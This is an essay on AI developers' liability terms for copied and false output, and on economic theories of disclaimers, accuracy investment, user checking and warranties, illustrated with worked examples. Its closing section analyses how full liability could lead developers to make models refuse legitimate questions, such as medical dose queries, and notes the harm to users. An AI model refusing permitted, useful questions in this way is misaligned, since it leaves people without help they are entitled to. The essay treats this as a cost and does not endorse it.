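Anthropic controls the defense and saves money if an exclusion applies, so its interests can diverge from the company's. If they cannot agree within 45 days on whether an exclusion applies, either can take the dispute to a private arbitrator. Meanwhile, the publisher's lawsuit may continue in court, and the company will have to pay its own lawyers if Anthropic has refused to defend it.

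If no exclusion applies and the publisher wins, Anthropic pays the whole $200,000 award, ten times the company's annual fees. The promise does not cover the weeks that staff spend finding and rewriting other guides. The Stack similarly noted that GitHub could settle a lawsuit for a customer and leave the customer to rewrite a great deal of code.

Now suppose the guide copied nothing, but it described a poisonous berry as edible, and a reader who ate the berry wins $200,000 from the company. Anthropic has no duty to defend this case. Even if the company overcame the disclaimer, it would still bear at least $180,000 of the loss because of the cap.

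### Copied and false output under the same contract

The other contracts treat copied output just as differently from false output. Google's entry on false output comes from older terms for its Workspace office software, as quoted in Synthedia's *Google Adds Broad Generative AI Indemnity*.

| Developer | If someone claims that output infringes copyright | If output is false |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Defends the customer and pays, with no cap | No promise of accuracy; customer must check facts; liability capped at 12 months' fees |
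| OpenAI | Defends the customer and pays, with no cap (May 2025 agreement) | No promise of accuracy; customer alone must evaluate output; liability capped at 12 months' fees |
| Microsoft | Defends the customer if it meets the conditions | Uses in which an error could cause injury or damage are at the customer's own risk |
| Google | Defends the customer for listed paid services | Warns that output may be inaccurate and is not designed to meet legal obligations |
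| Adobe | Defends the customer and pays up to $10,000 | No warranties of any kind about output |

OpenAI warrants that its services will broadly match their documentation. A customer could invoke that warranty if a documented feature didn't work, but the contract expressly disclaims any promise that content will be accurate.

Even for copyright, the developers don't guarantee clean output. Anthropic and Adobe both disclaim any implied warranty that output is free of infringement. Their indemnities cover certain lawsuits, so a customer that finds a copied passage and withdraws a print run before anyone sues has no claim under the indemnity.

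Although Microsoft protects its customers against copyright claims, it requires them to protect it against claims over dangerous errors. Its business terms say that its online services are not designed for uses in which a failure could cause death, serious injury, or physical or environmental damage. If a hospital builds a triage tool on Azure OpenAI and the tool wrongly sends a patient home, the patient might sue Microsoft. The hospital would then have to pay Microsoft's damages and legal fees, even if the patient alleged that Microsoft had designed the service negligently. No liability cap limits what the hospital owes.

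### Claims and payments so far

It is unclear whether any developer has paid out under one of these promises. Developers do not disclose in their contracts and announcements how often customers have asked for a defense, and they can settle a complaint before it becomes a public lawsuit. In early 2024 The Stack reported that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and AWS would not explain on the record how the policies would work, though it had asked several times over the previous few months. The Stack expected few suits against customers in the short term, because copyright owners were concentrating on the developers. When Adobe first offered its indemnity, one of its executives declined to tell Fast Company how much the company had set aside for legal costs.

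## The view that disclaimers cause too little investment in accuracy

A developer that disclaims liability for false answers saves little in damages by preventing them, and it can charge more for better accuracy only if buyers can see the improvement. On this view, disclaimers lead developers to make AI models less reliable than customers would be willing to pay for.

Developers may not offer answers backed by a promise of compensation, even if customers would pay more for them. Economists have found two reasons why a company may decline to make such a promise voluntarily, even when it would benefit customers as a group. One applies to companies in close competition, and the other to a company with market power.

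### When buyers cannot see accuracy

De Chiara and colleagues study a developer and an expert who uses its AI. The expert could be a surgeon choosing whether to operate on a patient or prescribe an established drug. The drug is the safe choice, and its payoff is set to zero. The operation is worth *V* to the surgeon, but with probability *q* it is wrong for this patient. If it is wrong, the patient suffers harm *H* and the surgeon also loses *d*, mainly in reputation.

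The developer moves first, setting a price and choosing how accurate to make the AI. Nobody else can see the accuracy it chooses. The surgeon knows the price and the baseline accuracy the developer can achieve with freely available technology, and decides whether to buy. The AI then recommends for or against the operation. The surgeon can check the recommendation at a cost *k*, and a check catches a false recommendation with probability *m*. Finally, the surgeon chooses between the operation and the drug.

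Accuracy here is the probability that the AI's recommendation rests on sound information. When it doesn't, the AI is hallucinating and its recommendation is right only half the time. An AI with an accuracy of 0.5 is therefore right 75% of the time.

Suppose first that the surgeon must compensate the patient and cannot recover anything from the developer. The developer then stays at baseline accuracy. The surgeon pays according to the accuracy she expects, so spending more on accuracy raises the developer's costs without raising its price. She understands this, so she expects baseline accuracy and pays only for that. The developer cannot prove its quality by charging more, because a developer that had spent nothing could charge the same.

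If the developer must compensate the patient instead, it improves the AI until the marginal cost of accuracy equals *qH*/2. A hallucination causes harm only if the operation is wrong for the patient (probability *q*) and the coin toss favors it (probability one-half), so preventing one saves the developer *qH*/2 on average. If the surgeon checks, the saving falls to (1 − *m*)*qH*/2, because the developer pays only for the false outputs that the checks miss.

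These results also hold if some of the harm falls on the expert rather than on a patient. An expert who bears all the harm is in the same position as a business customer under an effective disclaimer. The worst case is when outsiders bear the harm and cannot recover compensation from anyone. The developer then has no reason to invest in accuracy, and only reputation gives the expert a reason to be careful.

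### What the numbers look like

De Chiara and colleagues illustrate their results with *V* = 4, *d* = 4, *H* = 20, *q* = 0.3, *m* = 0.8 and *k* = 0.2, in arbitrary units. Raising accuracy by Δ from a baseline of *p*₀ costs

*c*[Δ(1 + *p*₀)]²/2, with *c* = 10,

so each improvement costs more than the last, and more still when the AI is already good.

At a baseline of 0.5, the marginal cost of accuracy is 10 × 1.5² × Δ, or 22.5Δ. A liable developer sets this equal to *qH*/2, which is 3, so Δ is about 0.13 and accuracy rises to 0.63. The table's other figures also come from applying the paper's formulas to its illustrative values. Joint surplus is what the developer and the surgeon gain together, after the costs of investment, checking and harm.

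| Baseline accuracy | Who is liable | Final accuracy | Does the surgeon check? | Chance of harm | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Developer | 0.63 | No | 5.5% | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | User | 0.50 | Yes | 1.5% | 1.12 |
| 0.5 | User, who can see accuracy | 0.64 | Yes | 1.1% | 1.33 |
| 0.8 | Developer | 0.89 | No | 1.6% | 2.19 |
| 0.8 | User | 0.80 | Yes | 0.6% | 2.04 |
| 0.8 | User, who can see accuracy | 0.94 | No | 1.0% | 2.22 |

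At a baseline of 0.5, user liability produces the higher surplus even though the developer invests nothing, because a liable surgeon checks the AI's advice. If the developer is liable, the surgeon risks only her reputation. With no information, her expected loss from operating would be 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, less than the operation's value of 4. She would therefore follow even a worthless recommendation to operate, so she has no reason to check it.

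At a baseline of 0.8 the ranking reverses and developer liability does better, although harm is still rarer under user liability. A more accurate AI misses fewer good operations, whereas a check can only stop bad ones. The surgeon operates successfully in 66% of cases when the developer is liable and in 57% when she is liable.

The ranking changes at a baseline of about 0.65. Liable users check only when the baseline is between about 0.14 and 0.89. Above 0.89, they trust the AI enough to skip the check, so user liability produces neither investment nor checking. This is the strongest part of the case against disclaimers because it implies that shifting liability to users becomes harder to justify as AI improves. A developer with a baseline below about 0.23 would rather not sell than accept liability. The cut-offs depend on the chosen values, so we cannot use them to judge whether a particular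 product is above or below a given cut-off.

The cases in which the surgeon can see how accurate the AI is matter most for contracts. In those cases, user liability gives the best possible outcome, because the developer can charge for every improvement the surgeon values. The disclaimer causes underinvestment only when buyers can't see accuracy, so the view depends heavily on evidence about what they can observe.

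### Caps, checking duties and low-risk uses

A liability cap usually leaves the developer with part of the harm. The paper allows for shared liability, and its formulas suggest that a small share does little to improve accuracy. Suppose the developer bears 5% of the harm, like the one whose customer pays $50,000 a year and suffers a direct loss of $1 million. With a baseline of 0.5 and the values above, users still check outputs and catch four-fifths of the false ones. The developer's marginal saving falls from 3 to 0.03, so it raises accuracy only from 0.5 to 0.501.

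Checking by users can also weaken a fully liable developer's incentive to invest in accuracy. If the surgeon's reputational loss were 20 instead of 4, she would check even without being liable. The developer would then raise accuracy only to about 0.53 instead of 0.63. De Chiara and colleagues show that better checking can therefore lead to inefficiently low accuracy.

In standard contracts, developers tell customers to verify output but give them nothing in return. A contract could instead make the developer pay whenever a customer checked the output and was harmed anyway. De Chiara and colleagues find that this rule leads to too much checking. Some users would check only to qualify for compensation, then go ahead whatever they found. Once the AI was good enough that nobody bothered to check, the developer would owe nothing and would stop investing. Users would also have to prove that they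 had checked, which may be difficult and expensive.

The case for developer liability is simpler when a decision carries little risk, which with the values above means a probability of harm below one-sixth. The surgeon then follows every recommendation to operate and checks none of them, whoever is liable. User liability therefore reduces investment in accuracy with no offsetting benefit, so developer liability always produces the higher surplus. Many everyday uses of AI probably resemble this case, because people act on an answer without checking it when harm is unlikely and checking is a nuisance.

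De Chiara and colleagues deliberately leave out most of the terms the developer and the user could agree on, including payments that depend on whether harm occurs. Their analysis therefore cannot explain why developers don't voluntarily offer compensation.

### Why competing companies cut compensation

*Should Consumers be Permitted to Waive Products Liability?* (Choi and Spier, 2014) shows how competition can drive such promises out of a market. The buyers in its theory know the terms they are accepting. The paper opens with the case of Joseph Mullan, a certified pilot who was hurt when his home-built plane crashed in 1980. He had helped draft the sales contract, which included a waiver of his claims.

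In their analysis, competing sellers choose a price, an amount of compensation and a level of precaution. Buyers can see the price and the compensation but not the precautions. They also know their own risk of an accident, which sellers don't. A seller spends on precautions only until another dollar would save less than a dollar in promised compensation. Buyers understand this, so they infer that a product is less safe when its seller promises less compensation.

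Suppose several developers sell an AI tool to accountants, and a false output costs an accountant $10,000. Without precautions, low-risk accountants have a 10% chance of this loss each year and high-risk accountants have a 30% chance. A developer can reduce both risks by *n* percentage points at a cost of 10*n*² dollars per customer. The efficient reduction is five points, which costs $250, because a sixth point would cost another $110 and reduce expected losses by only $100.

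A developer that promises full compensation will choose the five points. A low-risk accountant then costs it an average of $750 a year, with $250 going to precautions and an expected $500 to compensation (a 5% chance of paying $10,000). A high-risk accountant costs it $2,750. If the two groups are the same size and everyone pays the same price, the developer must charge $1,750 to cover its costs, which is $1,000 more than it costs to serve a low-risk accountant.

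A rival can attract low-risk accountants by offering less compensation at a much lower price. It has to cut the compensation until high-risk accountants no longer want the deal, because it would lose money on them. In this example, Choi and Spier's conditions give compensation of about $1,010 and a price of about $98.

Because the rival has so little to lose, it reduces the risk by only half a percentage point. A low-risk accountant now has a 9.5% chance of a loss instead of 5%. The price and the expected uncovered losses total about $950 a year, which is $200 more than the efficient contract would cost but $800 less than the average price. Low-risk accountants therefore knowingly choose the less reliable product. High-risk accountants keep full compensation and pay $2,750 for it.

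The market may not settle if high-risk buyers are rare. In this example, if they make up less than about 10% of accountants, a company could win everyone back by offering full compensation at an average price. A rival could then lure away the low-risk accountants again.

A law that required full compensation would end the undercutting and restore the five-point reduction. If the two groups were the same size, the average cost per accountant would fall by about $100. But low-risk accountants would pay $800 more than before, which would give them reason to oppose the law. Choi and Spier also warn that such a law can make things worse if some high-risk buyers gain less from the product than it costs to serve them. Full compensation at an average price may attract these buyers, or may raise the price so much that nobody buys.

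A footnote in their 2010 draft complicates the case against disclaimers. If buyers can see sellers' precautions but sellers still cannot see buyers' risks, competing sellers take the right precautions and offer no compensation. A seller that offers no warranty may therefore be investing efficiently or underinvesting.

### Why a dominant company may disclaim

A company with market power is at less risk of being undercut by competitors. Hua and Spier show that such a company may disclaim liability and invest too little in safety, even when buyers can see exactly how safe its product is. This can happen when the customers who benefit most from the product are also the ones it harms most often.

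Suppose a developer offers one annual subscription to equal numbers of light and heavy users. Both value access at $1,000 a year, plus $1 for every question they ask. Light users ask 100 questions and heavy users ask 1,000. Errors cost users 30 cents per question on average. The developer could reduce this to 10 cents by spending $60 per subscriber. The improvement would save a light user $20 and a heavy user $200, or $110 on average, so it is worth making.

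The developer wants to keep both groups, so it can charge no more than a light user will pay. That is $1,070 without compensation or the improvement, and the improvement would raise it to $1,090. The developer would spend $60 to earn an extra $20, so it leaves the errors in place. The table shows its profit per subscriber under each combination of choices, ignoring other costs.

| | Without the improvement | With the improvement |
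|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | $1,070 | $1,030 |
| Full compensation | $935 | $985 |

If the developer had to compensate users, it would make the improvement, because it would earn $985 with it and $935 without it. But it earns the most by disclaiming liability and not improving the model. Heavy users would receive ten times as much compensation as light users, which amounts to a discount for the customers who would have paid more.

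The people most exposed to harm can instead be those who value the product least. Experienced users, for example, may have fewer accidents because they are more skilled, as professional chefs do with sharp knives. When this is so, compensation works as a discount for reluctant buyers, so the company has a reason to offer it and invests efficiently.

Hua and Spier find that the problem persists in more realistic settings. If buyers cannot see quality, the company still offers less than full compensation and underinvests in safety whenever heavier users gain more from the product than lighter users do, before counting harm. If the company sells several versions at different prices and heavy users gain enough, it disclaims liability for every version and makes all but the one for the heaviest users less safe than they should be.

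A law requiring full compensation works less well if the company already sells to too few people, because liability raises the price and drives away more buyers. In one of Hua and Spier's simulations, where the harm is 0.5, the best mandatory payment is about 0.1. When safety is 25% more expensive to provide, the best payment is zero.

### Subscriptions and metered use

All three papers are theoretical. They show which way the incentives point, but not how many false outputs disclaimers cause.

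Flat subscriptions fit Hua and Spier's assumptions fairly well. A subscriber pays the same for ten questions a month as for a thousand, up to the plan's limits. Each question can bring a benefit but also a false answer, so the people who gain most may well be the most exposed to errors. Their theory also predicts complete disclaimers when heavy users gain enough, which matches the consumer contracts better than Choi and Spier's theory. With competing sellers, high-risk buyers should be able to pay extra for full compensation. Yet the six developers that Pandit and colleagues studied gave no assurance of accuracy on any plan, free or paid. Fear of attracting costly customers may explain why developers don't make generous promises by default, but not why none of the six sold an expensive plan that included one.

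Hua and Spier's argument is weaker when use is metered, meaning that customers pay according to how much text the AI processes. In the subscription example, the developer could instead charge per question and raise the price by 20 cents after the improvement. It would collect an extra $110 per customer on average, more than the $60 cost. Customers would still pay for the improvement only if they could see it.

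Metered prices reflect how much a customer uses a model but not how much harm an error could cause. A question about a drug dose may cost the same as a request for a birthday message. A developer that promised to compensate every loss at one metered price would attract customers whose questions are dangerous to get wrong, and a rival could charge everyone else less. This is the problem Choi and Spier describe, and it could remain even where the one Hua and Spier describe disappears. It should be less severe for large customers whose use the developer can inspect before it sets a price.

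De Chiara and colleagues' assumptions are closest to professional work, in which an expert uses AI to advise someone else. But they consider a single developer and a single sale, whereas defenders of market discipline rely on subscribers being able to leave after a bad month. De Chiara and colleagues also assume that whoever is liable can pay in full. If a disclaimer leaves a small medical practice liable for a loss far larger than it can afford, the practice has too little reason to check the AI's output, and the developer has no added reason to invest in accuracy.

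### Lawyers, clients and the scale of use

*Restraining ChatGPT* (Sarel 2023) applies the economics of accident law to false output. In the main example, a lawyer, Jack, asks ChatGPT to compare how American and European law treat people who innocently buy stolen phones. The answer suggests that both protect the buyer, but in the United States a thief generally cannot pass on good title to stolen goods. Jack usually handles other kinds of cases, so he misses the mistake and puts it in a court brief.

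Sarel is less concerned about Jack's own loss, because Jack had a contract with OpenAI and the two could in principle have agreed who would bear it. His client's loss is an externality, meaning that it falls on someone who cannot bargain with the person causing it. The three theories above suggest that Sarel dismisses Jack's loss too quickly, since even well-informed buyers can end up with contracts that lead to too little safety. But the client's position is worse, because the client's loss puts market pressure on OpenAI only if Jack changes what he buys.

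Sarel also considers a developer deciding whether to spend an extra hour reviewing its code before release. The hour costs the developer $100 in other income and reduces the chance of a $20,000 harm from 10% to 9%. Expected harm falls by $200, so the review is worthwhile.

Both of the usual liability rules lead the developer to do the review. Under strict liability, the developer pays for harm however careful it was, and the review lowers its expected cost from $2,000 to $1,900, including the $100 spent on the review. Under negligence, a developer that does the review owes nothing for any harm that still occurs, so its expected cost falls from $2,000 to $100.

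An effective disclaimer of both kinds of claim removes the incentive, because the hour still costs $100 but saves the developer nothing. If liability is instead capped at $240, as it is for a $20-a-month ChatGPT subscriber, the hour saves the developer $2.40.

Liability also affects how widely a developer releases its products. In another of Sarel's examples, a developer can launch one or two algorithms. Each needs $100 of precautions and still causes $2,000 of expected harm. The first earns $2,500 and the second $1,000. Society gains from the first but loses $1,100 from the second.

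A strictly liable developer launches only the first, because adding the second would turn a profit of $400 into a loss of $700. Under negligence it launches both and earns $3,300, since it owes nothing once it has taken the precautions. With a disclaimer it also launches both, and it can skip the precautions. Disclaimers may therefore discourage developers from improving AI and also encourage them to sell it for tasks at which it isn't yet reliable enough.

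A strictly liable developer has a reason to look for faults it doesn't yet know about, because it must pay for the harm they cause whether or not it knew of them. Under a negligence rule that considers only what the developer already knew, it might avoid buying a bug-detection tool so that it can't be blamed for ignoring the results. A developer protected by a disclaimer has no damages to avoid by finding faults, but it may still look for them to keep its customers.

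Removing disclaimers would not be enough if victims rarely sued. Sarel points out that the harm from misinformation can be spread thinly over many people, and that a client would normally blame their lawyer before the AI's developer. It may also be hard to prove what went wrong if the AI has since changed. Sarel therefore sees a possible role for regulation alongside liability.

Full compensation also gives Jack less reason to check the answer. Courts can deal with this by reducing or refusing damages when the victim was careless. Suppose Jack suffers a $1,000 loss that he could have cut to $800 by spending $50 on a check. He recovers only the $800 he could not have prevented under comparative negligence, and nothing under contributory negligence. Both rules require the court to know roughly what the check would have cost. If it wrongly puts the figure at $500, Jack can skip the check and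 still recover everything.

Sarel also discusses a solution that the economist Steven Shavell proposed for self-driving cars, in which the injurer pays damages to the state and the victim receives nothing. Applied to AI, this rule would solve the double moral hazard problem, which no division of the loss could solve in the earlier worked example. The developer would pay the state for the whole loss and the customer would also bear it, so each would have a full incentive to prevent it. But the customer with the $10,000 loss would get no compensation.

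## The view that markets and user checking do the work

Disclaimers may do little harm if customers already pay more for accurate models, and they may even help if users can catch false answers more easily than developers can prevent them. Defenders of the current contracts rely on both arguments.

### When buyers know the risk

*Liability rules and income distribution in product liability* (Hamada, 1976) is an early source for the first argument, that if buyers know how risky a product is, its price rewards safety no matter who is liable.

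Suppose competing developers sell AI subscriptions at cost, for $20 a month. Errors cost the average user $6 a month, and a developer can reduce this to $1 by spending another $2 per subscriber.

| | Original model | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Price if the developer pays for errors | $26 | $23 |
| Price with a disclaimer | $20 | $22 |
| Price with a disclaimer, plus the user's expected loss | $26 | $23 |

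An informed user chooses the improved model in both cases and saves $3. The disclaimer only determines whether the user pays the remaining $1 through the price or bears it directly.

The argument fails if users don't know these figures, as in De Chiara and colleagues' model of hidden accuracy.

Free users don't fit the argument either, because they pay nothing whether or not the model is reliable. The improvement would save a free user $5 a month, but the user can't pay the extra $2 without subscribing. The developer gains only what it earns by keeping that user, perhaps from advertising or the chance of a later subscription. If that is worth $1 a month, the developer won't spend $2. Free users still benefit if the developer improves the model for paying customers and gives everyone the same one.

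### Businesses that build on a model

Businesses that build their own products on a model can bargain over its quality. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes one developer that supplies several competing companies, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer wrong advice about canceling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, and the developer bears none of that damage.

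The developer first decides how much to spend on safety training, which in this model includes training against unqualified advice. The agencies then negotiate their fees, add training of their own and compete for customers. The part of an agency's costs that training can remove is *b*/*n*^β, where *b* is how much accidents cost, *n* is the effective amount of training data and β is how easily the AI learns. If β is 0.5, an agency needs four times as much data to halve these costs.

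The developer still has a reason to invest, because the agencies will pay higher fees for a safer model. Tsoy also finds that a version in which the developer is liable for accidents works much like the original, which supports Hamada's point.

But the developer may invest too little, because it receives only part of the benefit. Suppose it could spend $8 million to save the agencies $12 million, and bargaining would give it half the savings. The investment would make the industry $4 million better off, but the developer would lose $2 million. The agencies, by contrast, generally invest more than would maximize the industry's total profit, since each can win business from the others by lowering its own costs.

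Tsoy assumes that the agencies know how much the developer has invested when they negotiate. The analysis also covers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophes.

### Sales pressure and the cost of lawsuits

Polinsky and Shavell accept that buyers are often poorly informed, but argue that product liability may still add too little safety to justify its cost, especially for widely sold products. Journalists and regulators are quick to investigate a fault that affects thousands of people. Large companies also have more sales to lose, often across several products sold under the same name. This argument applies to the biggest AI developers, but not to many false answers, which cause small losses that nobody traces back to the model.

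Liability is redundant when buyers already pay for a precaution, as some do for electronic stability control, which helps to stop cars from skidding. But buyers may not understand the benefits of a shield that stops a lawnmower from throwing stones. Liability could then lead manufacturers to add the shield, though a court might fail to recognize its value for the same reason. Similarly, an AI developer might have an internal check that would prevent a tenth of the sources its model invents. Few users would notice if the check were missing, and a judge might never learn that it was possible.

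Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. Polinsky and Shavell estimate from US studies that for every dollar a victim receives, the two sides together spend about a dollar on legal and administrative costs.

Litigation costs can also drive away customers who would have benefited from the product. Suppose a product costs $10 to make and causes $1 of harm on average, so anyone who values it at more than $11 should buy it. If the buyer and the seller each expect to spend 40 cents on litigation, the effective price rises to $11.80. A buyer who values the product at $11.50 will go without it and lose a 50-cent benefit.

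Liability also has the advantage of putting the cost of accidents into the price, where buyers who underestimate the risk will see it. Polinsky and Shavell calculate that this benefit outweighs the distortion from legal costs only if buyers underestimate the risk by more than 50% or overestimate it by more than 100%. The table applies their formula to a subscription whose errors cause $6 of harm a month.

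| What buyers think errors cost | With a disclaimer, the effective price seems | With liability, the effective price seems |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | $2.00 too low | $3.33 too high |
| $3 | $3.00 too low | $3.00 too high |
| $2 | $4.00 too low | $2.67 too high |

The calculation concerns how many people subscribe, not how accurate the developer makes the model. It is therefore an argument about one drawback of liability, which greater accuracy could outweigh.

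The essay *Liability, Disclaimers, and Adverse Selection* uses legal costs to explain why businesses disclaim liability even though a disclaimer might make customers suspicious. Suppose a parking garage has a 0.1% chance of damaging a customer's property. A lawsuit would cost the garage $100,000 but give the customer only $10,000, so the garage pays an average of $100 per customer for protection worth $10 to each. If it puts up a disclaimer and cuts its price by $30, each customer is $20 better off and the garage gains $70 per customer.

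The example depends on an extreme gap between what the garage pays and what the customer receives. Under Polinsky and Shavell's assumptions, a defendant pays about $2 for every $1 the victim keeps. The garage would then expect to pay $20 for protection worth $10 to the customer, which leaves $10 to share instead of $90.

The essay also assumes that the garage stays as careful after it disclaims liability. If it dismissed its guard and the risk of loss rose to 0.4%, the expected loss for a customer with $10,000 of property would be $40, more than the $30 discount.

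Market pressure can also be weak when customers judge an industry as a whole. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that customers see the reputation of a company or an industry more easily than the quality of one product. If people conclude that "AI makes things up", a developer that fixes its own model shares the improved reputation with its rivals, so a careless developer can benefit from others' work.

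Polinsky and Shavell do not extend their criticism of liability to harm to third parties, because market pressure does not protect them. The product's price also leaves out third parties' losses unless the developer is liable, so people may use the product too much. The argument supports disclaimers between a developer and a well-informed customer, but not leaving third parties without a remedy.

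### Who can prevent a loss more cheaply

In 1981, the law professor George Priest proposed an "investment theory" of warranties. According to Whitford (1982), in *Comment on A Theory of the Consumer Product Warranty*, the theory predicts that a warranty will assign each avoidable loss to the side that can avoid it at the lowest cost. For example, a refrigerator warranty may exclude a dislodged shelf because the owner can put it back more cheaply than the manufacturer can send someone to do it.

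Under the theory, unavoidable losses should fall on the side that can insure them more cheaply. This is often the buyer when potential losses vary widely, because the manufacturer cannot easily tell which buyers have more to lose. This could explain why AI contracts exclude lost profits. The same false sales figure might cost a bakery $100 and an investment fund $1 million. With the exclusion, the fund can buy insurance to match the risk it knows it faces, and the bakery avoids paying for protection it doesn't need.

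Priest accepted that most consumers don't know a warranty's terms when they buy, but argued that their preferences still influence those terms. A company that relies on repeat customers won't want them to discover poor coverage after something breaks, and companies may compete for the few customers who read the terms.

That second mechanism is probably weak for consumer AI. The customers most likely to read the terms are businesses with lawyers, and developers can offer them separate contracts, so a better warranty negotiated by a bank doesn't help a person on a $20 plan.

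Priest tested his theory on 62 product warranties from 1974. He found no sign that manufacturers with more market power offered worse terms, as they would if they were simply exploiting buyers. The terms also varied a great deal, which he attributed to differences in who could prevent or insure each loss. He concluded that courts should generally enforce disclaimers, because overriding them would lead to more defects.

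Whitford agreed that these considerations influence warranties but argued that many others do too. Some clauses may be a lawyer's afterthought. Buyers may also care too much about a low price today and too little about a loss years later. In Priest's sample, both clothes dryer warranties excluded consequential losses, while no kitchen range warranty did. Yet losses from faulty dryers seem unlikely to vary more than losses from faulty ranges. If Priest's theory explains only part of what warranties contain, a court that overrides a disclaimer may sometimes improve the allocation of losses.

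AI contracts support Priest's theory less than his own sample did. He relied heavily on the variation between warranties, but almost all the AI products in Newman and Sawicki's survey have terms that exclude or limit warranties. Those products range from photo editors to general chatbots, and their users surely differ in how easily they can spot a mistake. A theory that assigns each loss to the side that can prevent or insure against it at lower cost should predict more exceptions.

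### Why the best warranty is partial

Priest's theory is simplest when only one side can prevent a loss. Cooper and Ross analyze the harder case of double moral hazard, in which both sides can. *Double Moral Hazard*, by Coricelli and Luini, describes the model as a two-stage game. The buyer and seller first agree on a price and a warranty payment. Then the seller chooses the product's quality and the buyer independently chooses how carefully to use it.

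Let *L* be the loss from a failure and *s* the share of it that the warranty makes the seller pay. The seller improves quality until the next improvement costs as much as it saves in payments:

*marginal cost of quality = s × L × reduction in the chance of failure*

The buyer takes care until the next precaution costs as much as it saves in uncovered losses:

*marginal cost of care = (1 − s) × L × reduction in the chance of failure*

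The developer and the user would both act efficiently only if each bore the whole loss. A warranty can only divide the loss between them, so the best warranty leaves each with part of it.

Suppose a business uses a model to write reports, and each false report costs the business $1,000. Without precautions, 20% of reports are false. The developer can reduce this rate by *x* percentage points at a cost of *x*² dollars per report, and the business can reduce it by *y* points at a cost of *y*² dollars per report. Each point removed saves $10 per report, so the total cost is lowest when the developer and the business each remove five points.

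| Developer's share of the loss | Points removed by the developer | Points removed by the business | Joint gain per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5 | $25.00 |
| 5% | 0.25 | 4.75 | $27.38 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 | $37.50 |
| 100% | 5 | 0 | $25.00 |
| Ideal, if each could see the other's effort | 5 | 5 | $50.00 |

In each of the first four rows, 15% of reports remain false. The even split is better because two moderate efforts cost less than one large effort. Sharing the loss helps here because both sides can take partial precautions, whereas no split could work in the introductory worked example because each side had only one all-or-nothing precaution.

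The developer's best share depends on what precautions cost each party. It would fall to 20% if the business could achieve the same reduction at a quarter of the developer's cost, and rise to 80% if the business's precautions cost four times as much as the developer's.

This model supports partial cover, but not almost no cover. In the example, having the developer bear 5% of the loss is best only if its precautions cost 19 times as much as the business's, and having it bear none is never best. When the business bears the whole loss, it checks so much that its last checks barely save more than they cost, while the developer has not taken even its cheapest precautions. Shifting a small share of the loss to the developer therefore gains more than it costs. Tan (1988), in *Monopoly Provision of Product Warranties*, likewise finds that a seller with no warranty obligations chooses the lowest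 possible quality if buyers cannot see quality and nothing else rewards it.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same principle to AI systems with many contributors, including the suppliers of the data, the model and the software around it. If several contributors can reduce the expected harm, a rule that leaves any of them with no exposure to loss encourages that contributor to invest too little in reducing it. Reputation can provide some of this exposure, so a developer that stands to lose many customers needs a smaller share of the legal liability than the example suggests.

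Tan shows that a larger warranty payment can increase failures if the user's care matters more than the developer's quality. A very large payment might even lead buyers to break a product on purpose. An AI user who received $1,000 for every false answer could keep asking obscure questions until the model got one wrong.

The table assumes that the developer's work does not change how much a user's check achieves. In practice, a check finds fewer errors when the model makes fewer, so accuracy and checking are partly substitutes. Coricelli and Luini report that the theory gives ambiguous results in this case.

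Cooper and Ross's later model suggests sharing the loss differently, by giving full cover for a short time. A manufacturer chooses a product's quality once, during production, but the owner must take care of the product for years. A short warranty can make the manufacturer pay for poor quality and still leave the owner reason to take care of the product afterwards. This works less well for AI services because the developer can replace the model after the sale. A full guarantee for the first three months would give the developer no reason to keep the model accurate in the fourth.

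### A poem, a legal citation and a drug dose

The same general-purpose model may write a birthday poem, find a precedent for a court filing and state the dose of a medicine. The developer often can't tell from a question what depends on the answer. For example, someone who asks about a dose may be treating a child or writing a novel.

Suppose 1% of answers are wrong in each case, and a check always catches the mistake. The table shows the costs for 10,000 answers.

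| Use | Number of answers | Loss from a wrong answer | Total expected loss without checks | Cost of checking one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem | 9,000 | $1 | $90 | Not worth checking |
| Legal citation | 900 | $5,000 | $45,000 | $10 |
| Drug dose | 100 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $5 |

If the lawyers and the people asking about doses check their answers, they spend $9,500 and prevent $145,000 of losses. If nobody checks and the developer pays for every loss, it has to add about $14.50 to the price of each answer, even when the answer is a poem. Only the users know which answers need checking, so a contract that makes them responsible for it can save a lot of money.

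It may still make sense for the developer to improve the model, because an improvement that costs more than checking one answer may cost less than checking all of them. Suppose a lawyer spends $10 checking each citation when the error rate is 1%. If the developer reduced the rate to 0.1%, the expected loss from an unchecked citation would be $5. A lawyer who considered only these costs would stop checking and save $5 per citation, or $5 million over a million citations. The developer would pay for the improvement once, whereas users pay for every check.

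The user also has to be able to check the model's answers. A pharmacist can look up a dose in seconds, but someone caring for a relative may not know which source to trust. Both may use the same service under the same disclaimer.

Even capable users check too little when most of the harm falls on someone else. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that businesses deploying AI agents weigh the cost of verification against only their own share of the loss. If a $10 check would prevent $50 of expected harm but the business would bear only $5 of it, the business skips the check. A disclaimer encourages users to check for losses they will suffer or have to compensate, but not for other losses.

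### Higher prices, refusals and withdrawn services

Full liability could also make a developer refuse questions that it should answer. Suppose that after a careful user checks the dose, an answer is still worth $20 to the user and causes an average of $2 in harm. Ignoring the cost of running the model, society gains an average of $18 per answer. But a developer that earns 10 cents per answer and must pay for all the harm expects to lose $1.90, so it has a reason to refuse.

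Developers have an incentive to make models refuse questions because they pay for the harm an answer causes but receive only a small part of its benefit. They usually pay nothing for the harm a refusal causes, even if the user then guesses a medication dose. A model that refused every medical question would give no false medical answers, but many of its users would be worse off.

A developer could instead charge the user another $2. This might work for a specialist medical service, but it is harder with a flat subscription or a free plan. The novelist would also have to pay the extra $2 unless the developer could tell the two users apart.

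The same pressure can take products away from buyers entirely. Polinsky and Shavell warn that litigation costs may raise prices so much that a manufacturer withdraws a product or goes out of business, which harms everyone who would have bought it. Tsoy finds that minimum safety rules increase investment in safety, but strict ones reduce profits and might slow adoption or drive the developer from the market.

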